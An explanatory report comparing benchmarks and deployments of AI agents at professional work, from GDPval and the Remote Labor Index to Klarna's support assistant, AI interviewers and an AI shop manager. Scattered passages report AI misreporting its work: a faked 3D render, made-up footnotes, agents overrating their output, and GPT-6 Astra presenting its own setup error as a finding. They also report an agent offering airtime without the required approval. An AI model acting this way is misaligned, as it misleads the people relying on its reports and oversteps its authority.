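The ratings suggest that the 84.9% from April is out of date. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. The gap implies that GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 81% against GPT-5.5, which had matched or beaten the professionals in most comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably do better against the professionals than GPT-5.5 did, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because AI judges may not value the same things as human experts.

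### How much time AI saves after checking

OpenAI announced that leading models can complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. OpenAI notes in the same announcement that these figures count only the time the model takes to generate its answer and the price of running it, and leave out the human work of checking the answer, correcting it and putting it to use.

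Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the share of its work that the reviewer accepts, and *H* the time the professional needs to do the task alone. It is the same calculation as for the accounts assistant and her reconciliation, with the model's own running time added.

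On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals before any checking, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes. For *w* the paper uses 39.0%. It defines *w* as the rate of outright wins, but that number is almost identical to GPT-5's win-or-tie rate, so it seems to include ties. The expected time is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

After accounting for review and redoing, using GPT-5 saves the professional 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. Its speed advantage falls from 90 times to 1.12 times. Its cost advantage falls from 474 times to 1.18 times, because $361 of professional labour is replaced by about $307 of review, redoing and a small charge for the AI.

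GPT-5.5's 84.9% allows a rough update. If the other figures stay the same, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404 ≈ 175 minutes,

which is 2.3 times faster than working by hand. The cost falls to about $141, or 2.6 times cheaper. GPT-5.5 may take more or less time than GPT-5 to generate its work, but this matters little. Even if it took 20 minutes, the whole process would still be 2.1 times faster.

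| Share of AI work accepted | Generating and reviewing | Expected redoing | Total | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 110 min | 354 min | 464 min | 0.87× |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 114 min | 246 min | 360 min | 1.12× |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate) | 114 min | 61 min | 175 min | 2.3× |
| 100% | 114 min | 0 min | 114 min | 3.6× |

The professional would have finished sooner without trying GPT-4o. With GPT-5's running time, trying the AI first saves time only if the reviewer accepts more than 28% of its work. Even if the reviewer always accepted the work, the process would be only 3.6 times faster, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking it. An employer could get close to a 90-fold speedup only by using the AI's work unchecked.

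As the AI improves, the time saved depends more on how long review takes. If review took only 30 minutes, GPT-5's acceptance rate would make the process 1.4 times as fast as working by hand, up from 1.12, and GPT-5.5's would make it 4.2 times as fast, up from 2.3.

Thirty minutes of review may be realistic for some tasks. The 109 minutes come from graders who were seeing the question for the first time and had to compare several deliverables. A manager who set the task already knows what she wants, but she has no professional's version beside the AI's to help her notice what is missing.

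Using the win-or-tie rate for *w* is also questionable, because it assumes that the reviewer rejects everything an expert could have done better. Most managers accept work that is good enough. If a reviewer had rejected only the 18% of GPT-5's deliverables that were unfit for use, the expected time would have been about 186 minutes, or 2.2 times faster than working by hand. Lowering the standard from "as good as an expert's" to "usable" saves almost as much time as moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

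The formula also disadvantages the AI by assuming that the professional starts from scratch after rejecting its work. Someone who receives a sound report with ugly tables would fix only the tables. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time managers spend reviewing professionals' work and the chance that this work is unsatisfactory.

The main omission that makes these savings estimates too high is the cost of severe errors. At GPT-5's acceptance rate, the saving is $54 per task. If 2% of deliverables are catastrophic and the reviewer misses one in five of those, a catastrophic deliverable gets through once in 250 tasks. An average loss of more than $13,500 each time would wipe out the saving. A loss that large is hard to imagine for a stage plot, but not for legal or medical advice.

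### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues limit their conclusions to self-contained knowledge work on a computer. They excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's proprietary software or communication between people. That would leave out much of the accounts assistant's week. An agent could be tested on reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, but it would not have to call a customer who paid the wrong amount, or know that this customer always pays the wrong amount.

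The tasks also come with the brief already written. Experts who graded the tasks considered 89% of them well specified. To see how much this helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used only GPT-5 and an earlier version of the task set, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a 2026 model.

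GDPval's 85% is a rate for single deliverables made from instructions that somebody else has already worked out, and working out good instructions may be much of the hard part. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval's tasks start after that decision. They also end at the first submission, so a model never has to revise a document when the client changes her mind, or rethink an analysis after spotting an anomaly. Other tests, such as the Remote Labor Index, use complete freelance projects.

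## Tests of whole assignments and workdays

AI agents score much lower on tests built from whole projects or working days than on GDPval. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, but on only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count ties in the AI's favour, so the gap probably comes more from the kind of work than from a stricter standard.

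### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the freelancers came from the online marketplace Upwork, where each had already worked at least 2,000 hours. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, and clients paid an average of about $600, or roughly $21 an hour. The human baseline is therefore the work of experienced but fairly cheap professionals.

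The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to return the finished work. One client supplied photographs of a set of earbuds and wanted a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The job took the freelancer 60 hours. Another client wanted "Singin' in the Rain" arranged for particular instruments and supplied a link to a recording.

Human judges then compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, says the judges rate the work as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard. Three judges vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work at least meets the standard. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among the judges, but nearly all the work fails, so judges would often agree by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 3%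 of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. On 240 projects, the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% means going from 6 acceptable deliverables to 38. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, but the difference is too small to matter, since the margin of error on that rate is nearly five points either way. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best agents can probably do more now.

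Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham explain that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip where the project needed one. It had also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were both tested under the new conditions, so the difference between their results is better evidence of progress in the models themselves.

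Fable 5 had a larger budget, of up to $150 per project against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. If it had spent the full amount on every project, the 38 acceptable deliverables would have cost about $950 each, which is more than the average freelancer's fee. It spent less than that, since the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough that most projects would finish without reaching it. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit an agent would also pay far less, but otherwise the client has to pay for the failures too, and for somebody to find them.

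In one project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a home. The brief called for a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom, which are supposed to be views of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture but had faked it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without any surface materials. Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but the work was still not good enough for a client to accept as finished.

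Sehwag, a researcher on the index, gives a similar example in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. An agent can design a beautiful window, but nobody will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong.

The automation rate treats a near miss and a useless deliverable alike. Another client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A jeweller might be able to fix those prongs in much less time than modelling the whole ring would take. The 15.8% rate therefore measures how often a client could do without the freelancer, and leaves out any time the freelancer could save by starting from the AI's version.

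Agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken freelancers longer, whereas on GDPval their success rate fell as tasks got longer. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to human time being a poor guide to difficulty for AI across such varied work. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled professional but beyond current agents, while an agent can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. In February, Brand and Burnham had suggested that long projects were one reason for the low scores. The July results make that less likely, although a modest decline could go undetected with at most 38 successes per model.

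### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three of his own tasks. He picked work that he expected to be hard for AI, and spent between 30 and 60 minutes on each task trying to get an agent to do it. Epoch AI reported that none of the results was good enough to use:

- Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the original's.
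- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After he had given it about forty comments, he still thought it would be easier to start again himself.
- ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied an article into the publishing platform Substack but made up the footnotes.

At one point Atlas's cursor hovered over the publish button. Clicking it would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026. He thought the chance would reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

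*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of this trial from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks based on work Epoch does regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the five areas the tasks covered: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

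Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, with work that met an average of 65% of the requirements in the rubrics, which contain the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. Only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

The 65% figure also doesn't mean that the agents did 65% of the work. Suppose a research report has to meet twenty requirements, and an agent meets thirteen by finding the data, drawing the charts and formatting the text correctly. If it reaches the wrong conclusion, the employee who takes over may have to redo most of the thinking.

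Something like this happened when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a manager who read only the write-up might have believed it.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or work out a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

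These are strict conditions for a comparison with a new employee. A new employee's first draft would probably miss some requirements too, but a manager would comment on it and the employee would revise it. Ho's trial suggests that feedback doesn't always fix an AI's draft, but he used a model from the previous year. The test is also small, and all 11 tasks come from one research organisation.

Epoch removed another task from the test, making a basic chart, because AI can now do it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has partly automated this step in its daily work. This is an example of AI taking over a task, though Hong and colleagues don't suggest that anyone lost a job. The removal also affects how to read the 65%, because a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep showing that AI fails.

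Newer models have not changed this result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, so even the models with the highest general scores could not do this work unaided.

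### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam covers a much wider range of work than Epoch's test. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) developed it with more than 250 experts, who contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though some tasks still await a final quality check. Sun and colleagues have published only about a tenth of the tasks, to stop developers from training their models on the rest.

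The agent works on a remote computer with the software a professional would use. One suitable task is to take a running cheetah from one video and put it into a video of a race. The agent has to track the animal, cut it out of each frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours, and the result looks wrong if any of these steps goes badly.

Agents' Last Exam doesn't rely on human judges, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do. It uses fixed checks against an expert's version or a rubric, so Sun and colleagues exclude work that has no clearly correct result, including anything that depends mainly on taste. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, but accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original's. The low scores therefore can't be due to judges who disliked the AI's style.

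The strongest agent that Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored below 50% on the test's easiest tier and below 10% on the hardest. On average, the mainstream agents fully passed under 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. The same GPT-5.5 agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work that an agent can do by typing commands.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and agents have become better at using software since then. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Newer models would probably do better on Agents' Last Exam than GPT-5.5 did, but it is hard to guess by how much, because tasks such as moving a cheetah from one video to another require more than knowing how to operate the software.

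### A simulated day at work

An employee also has to deal with colleagues, and none of these tests includes any. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) puts an agent in an employee's position for a simulated working day. It has 100 such days across 60 occupations, with 482 colleagues in total. AI models play the colleagues, who have their own goals and authority to make decisions. The agent starts with a folder of the material that a new employee would receive, such as the company handbook, but no assigned task. Its work arrives by email, chat and calendar.

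Most of this work is technically easy, such as updating a schedule or writing to a customer. The hard part is knowing whose approval the agent needs, what it may tell people and when it should wait. An AI judge marks each day against an average of nearly six requirements, more than a quarter of which are things the agent must not do. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement.

On one of these days, the agent is the programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the test, updated the listings and told the newsroom. But it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, and the advertiser replied as if the slot were available. The advertiser's contract, which was in Astra's files, required the sales manager's written agreement. Astra made the same kind of mistake on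 a second attempt and passed every check on a third.

Barres and colleagues ran every task three times. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of attempts. It passed 84.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 50.0% all three times.

Astra passed half the tasks all three times, about a third some of the time and 16% never. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have passed only about 32% of them all three times, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. An employer could safely give it the half it always passed, but would have to find out which tasks those were. One successful trial wouldn't be enough to identify them, because if Astra succeeds in a single trial of a randomly chosen task, the chance that it passed that task all three times is about 73%.

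On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were difficult for technical reasons and 69.7% of those that were difficult because of other people. Within the second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion and fairness. Giving the agents more time to reason cut their failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%.

General progress in AI may not quickly make agents better at keeping confidences. Barres and colleagues found that models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had a correlation of only 0.30 with how well they kept confidences, compared with 0.87 for their performance on all the other checks. The lower figure is imprecise because it is based on only eleven models, but it gives employers a reason to test discretion separately before letting an agent write to customers.

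Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the same simulated days. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The test was unusually hard for AI because the researchers had kept only tasks that at least one of four AI models had failed at least once, which makes the agents' results more impressive.

But the professionals were also at a disadvantage, because they were as new to the simulated company as the agent was. A real programming director who had worked with the same sales manager for three years would hardly need to look up who approves replacement airtime. The test fairly compares an agent with someone on their first day, but it doesn't show how an agent compares with the person it would replace.

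### Why the scores are so much lower than GDPval's

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly documents and spreadsheets, with a full brief | An expert prefers the AI's version or calls a tie | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly design and multimedia | Judges rate the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
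| Epoch AI's own work | Research, graphics and data tools | The work meets every requirement | 65% of requirements met on average (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | Long projects in professional software | The result passes fixed checks | Under 10% (GPT-5.5) |
| CoworkerBench | A day among simulated colleagues | The agent meets every requirement | 68.2% of single attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

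The percentages in the last column measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. But GPT-5.5 appears at both ends of the range, so the spread can't be explained just by weaker models being used on the harder tests.

For the Remote Labor Index, the mix of tasks is probably the main reason. Its researchers chose projects whose results judges could look at or listen to, so it includes a lot of animation, 3D modelling and audio. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and produce text or office files. Brand and Burnham point out that AI models are generally weaker at work that combines images, sound and video than at work with text.

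The mix of tasks in a test can greatly change the average score. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of written tasks and 5% of multimedia projects. It would score 72.5% on a test that is nine-tenths written and 12.5% on one that is nine-tenths multimedia. Neither figure would be much use to the manager of an accounts department, because her staff don't make animations and their written work may be easier or harder than the test's.

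Many of these projects also require the agent to operate software through its windows and menus. An agent can produce a report or a spreadsheet by writing text and code, but to finish the bathroom, it has to build a 3D model, look at it from several angles, notice that a wall is misshapen and repair it. The agents in the Remote Labor Index lack some of the tools many professionals use. Photoshop and some other popular programs don't run on the agents' Linux system, so they have to use free alternatives.

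Missing context does little to explain agents' results on the Remote Labor Index, because its projects, like GDPval's tasks, come with all the necessary information. At most, the agent is at a disadvantage because it can't ask the client a question halfway through, as a freelancer could. Context matters much more in Epoch's test, where the agent has to work out what a good Epoch chart looks like, and in CoworkerBench, where it has to find out who is allowed to make a decision.

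*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty, which is the difficulty of getting the information and authority a task requires. For example, an employee in human resources may have to determine people's official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and these sources may contradict one another. Of the 522 prominent AI tests the researchers examined, only 118 claim to cover any aspect of organisational difficulty, and work with colleagues is almost entirely absent.

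In the same morning, an accounts assistant faces a technical problem, such as matching a payment to two invoices, and an organisational one, such as deciding whether she may tell a worried supplier that the company is short of cash this month. An agent that reconciles accounts perfectly could still make the wrong decision about what to tell the supplier.

Another reason is that Epoch, Agents' Last Exam and CoworkerBench use a pass mark, while GDPval uses graders' preferences. A memo with a wrong figure can beat a worse memo on GDPval, but it would fail Epoch's test no matter how bad the other memo was. Small chances of failure also add up across requirements, as they do across the steps of a reconciliation. An agent with an independent 93% chance of meeting each requirement in CoworkerBench would pass only about two-thirds of the days.

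People can also miss a pass mark, as the professionals in CoworkerBench did, so an agent's low score doesn't mean that a person would have done better.

Finally, some of these tests are hard because researchers selected tasks that are hard for AI. Ho deliberately chose difficult work, CoworkerBench kept only tasks that some model had failed, and Epoch dropped its chart task once Fable 5.1 could do it. An office whose staff spend much of their week making such charts would get more out of the same agents than these scores suggest.

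## Customer support, recruitment, persuasion and management

AI agents now answer customers, interview job applicants and ask for donations without a human employee in the conversation. In some controlled comparisons they get better results than people. Most of the evidence comes from companies that use the AI and from field experiments, which reflect real customers and applicants better than a simulated office does. In the best-documented cases people still kept part of the job, and how far AI replaces them depends more on the size of that part than on how well the AI did the rest.

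### Klarna's 700 support workers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim that AI does the work of support staff. Klarna (2024) announced in February that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company equated this with the work of 700 full-time employees. It also said the assistant matched people on customer satisfaction, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

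The figure of 700 depends on how Klarna converts chats into jobs. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations, each would handle about 150 per working day, or one every three minutes. But if every conversation took 11 minutes of one person's time, Klarna would need about 2,600 people. The 11 minutes may include waiting, and support workers often handle several chats at once, so 700 could be reasonable, but it is still an estimate rather than a count of people on a payroll.

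Equal satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, because the AI and the staff probably get different questions. Suppose staff satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If the AI takes only easy questions, and three-quarters of the questions left for staff are hard, staff will satisfy 75% of their customers. An AI that also satisfied 75% would match their score while doing 15 points worse than staff do on easy questions. The drop in repeat inquiries is more encouraging, but some customers stop asking because they have given up.

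One user quoted by Fortune (2025) found that Klarna's assistant recited the company's documentation accurately and quickly passed him to a person. He called it "a filter to get to customer support". Such a filter can save a lot of work, but employees still have to answer the customers it passes on.

Klarna shrank mainly by not replacing people who left. According to Finextra, its workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year through attrition, and chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000, largely thanks to AI. If Klarna left those jobs unfilled because of AI, this is displacement even without dismissals. Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna also laid off workers when it introduced the assistant, which conflicts with the company's account.

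In May 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer support again. Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a human, and Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* called the change a significant reversal. But the hiring began as a pilot with two freelancers, according to Fortune, and Klarna still expected its workforce to shrink. Siemiatkowski also disputed the headlines, saying in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* that the company is giving AI more customer service work. Klarna seems to have given up the idea of support without people, while continuing to use AI for most support requests.

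Customer Experience Dive reports that by November 2025 Siemiatkowski was claiming the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown 104%. That period starts more than a year before the assistant launched, and the headcount covers the whole company, including its engineers, rather than customer support alone. It may also exclude many of the people whose work the assistant took over. Maginative reports that Klarna wanted its new freelancers eventually to replace outsourced support workers, who would normally be on a contractor's payroll. If those workers lost their jobs to AI, the contractor's headcount would fall, not Klarna's.

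All these figures come from Klarna. Auditors check a company's revenue and costs, but "853 full-time employees" is management's own estimate.

### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents had reduced the need for them. This claim is much larger than Klarna's and concerns actual posts. However, Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support, so Benioff had a commercial reason to make the change sound dramatic. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the support workers into other roles, such as sales. The cut of about 4,000 therefore overstates how many people lost their jobs, though it could be a fair count of the support posts that disappeared.

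Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cuts more clearly than Klarna did. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It had introduced a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant, and offered to let the workers stay.

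The bank's claim and the union's could both be true. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, the bot would be useful, but staff would still have 1,000 more calls to answer than before. The overtime was better evidence than the bot's call count of whether the bank could spare 45 people. The union had an interest in the dispute, but the bank's admission makes the union's account more credible.

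### AI that helps support workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* is much stronger research than any of these company statements, but it measures how much an AI tool helped customer support workers. The AI suggested replies and the workers decided what to send, so the results cannot show how well the AI would have done alone.

The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with others who were still waiting. This helps separate the tool's effect from other changes at the company, such as an easier month. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, reports a sample of 5,179 support workers. They resolved about 14% more issues per hour with the tool, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

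Workers varied widely around that average. In the 2023 version of the study, novice and low-skilled workers resolved 34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced and skilled gained very little. One explanation is that the AI had learned from the best workers' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, finds signs that AI can even disrupt how top performers work.

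A tool that only assists workers can still reduce employment. If 100 workers each resolve 14% more issues and the number of issues stays the same, 88 of them could do all the work. Among 100 novices, whose gain was 34%, 75 could. The company might instead answer customers faster or take on more of them, and the study found that fewer workers quit after getting the tool. But a 14% productivity gain is not evidence that the company could do without the remaining 88 workers.

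### Interviewing job applicants

The best field experiment on AI doing a whole task in place of people comes from recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), an AI voice agent interviewed applicants for real jobs. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was filling 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

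The firm received 70,884 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible ones to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison uses the 53,660 assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer. Because the assignment was random, the applicants in these two groups should have been equally good on average.

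Human recruiters then evaluated every interview alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire. Applicants whom the AI had interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. Job starts rose by 18%, and so did the number of people who stayed at least a month. Professional recruiters had not predicted these gains (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, first version).

Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired, which suggests that the increase in offers did not come merely from the AI making weak applicants sound better. The firm kept more workers because it hired more. Starts and one-month retention rose by the same proportion, so those who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as other new hires.

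Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage largely to consistency. Different recruiters run interviews differently, and the same recruiter may skip a question at the end of a long day. The AI's interviews followed a more regular structure while still responding to what each applicant said, which was associated with collecting more of the information recruiters use. The benefit should therefore be largest where many people conduct the same interview thousands of times, and smaller for a wholesaler that hires one accounts assistant every few years.

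The human baseline suits the question unusually well because it consists of the recruiters who would otherwise have conducted the interviews. But the experiment covers only one firm, one country and one type of job.

The AI interviewer also replaced only one task in the recruiters' jobs, and may have made another slower. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Suppose a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes interviewing each applicant and 5 minutes reviewing the interview. With an AI interviewer and a 10-minute review, the recruiter's time per applicant would fall from 25 minutes to 10. The firm could then manage with far fewer recruiters, but would still need some to review the interviews.

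Applicants also have to be willing to talk to the AI. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), a separate study of AI-assisted recruitment, a company invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who drop out may be less interested in the job, or they may be good applicants with other offers, and a company that considers only completed interviews would not find out which.

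### Raising money for charity

AI far outperformed experienced professionals at persuading people to donate. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each held text conversations with randomly assigned participants, who could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

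A conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence, both compared with a chat about something unrelated. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of about 15 pence is more certain, with a margin of error of 3.4 pence either way.

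The canvassers had good reason to try hard, because they earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three related experiments to measure how much conversations changed people's opinions on political issues. The AI also beat ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the two experiments without canvassers, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. These results make it hard to argue that the AI won because the researchers chose weak opponents.

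It is easier to argue that the researchers chose a medium that suits AI. In the political conversations, debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When they limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters coached with a tool built around the AI that beat them.

A canvasser on a doorstep does not have this disadvantage. Saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes whether a person or an AI is speaking, and few people will listen to a stranger that long without interrupting. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a slower AI on donations, so speed may matter less for donations. But the results are much better evidence about replacing people who send campaign texts than about replacing people who knock on doors.

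The task also skipped the hardest part of many canvassers' work, getting people to stop and talk, because the participants had already signed up for a paid study. They were giving away a £1 bonus, whereas AppcoUK had raised an average of about £36 from each Save the Children donor. Asking somebody for £36 of their own money could require different skills.

Charities also care whether the effect lasts. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, they detected no remaining effect from either Claude or the canvassers. The AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the researchers checked again, typically after ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

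A charity would also have to check whether the AI's claims were true. In the political conversations, speakers who made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. An AI fundraiser could therefore raise more money this month while misleading donors about where it goes, and the charity would not see the problem in its donation figures.

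### The shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has gone further than most in putting AI in charge of people. In spring 2026 it gave Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to run a profitable shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, hired the staff and planned their shifts. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of the employees.

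The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The handbook Luna had written required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, TechFeed reports.

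Andon Labs' staff then steered Luna towards a decision by asking it to search its memory for the rules, asking it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit", and telling it that it had already given warnings. Luna first recommended another formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

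The *Time* headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) therefore overstates Luna's part in the firing. A manager who is asked whether an employee is really the right fit can guess which answer the boss expects. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and concluded that the most advanced would also have dismissed the worker. If the replays included the same prompts, they show that these models agree with a strong hint, but not that they would have noticed the problem without one.

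Luna lost the staff rota as well as the handbook. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, this happened the day after the shop opened, and Luna emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. An agent that runs for months can't fit everything into its context window at once, so it has to save notes and look them up later. Luna could apply its attendance policy once somebody told it to look the policy up, but a manager has to remember that the policy exists when an employee arrives late.

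The Star reports that the version of Claude involved was Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web reports that it was the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is unclear how far a newer model would already have fixed these problems.

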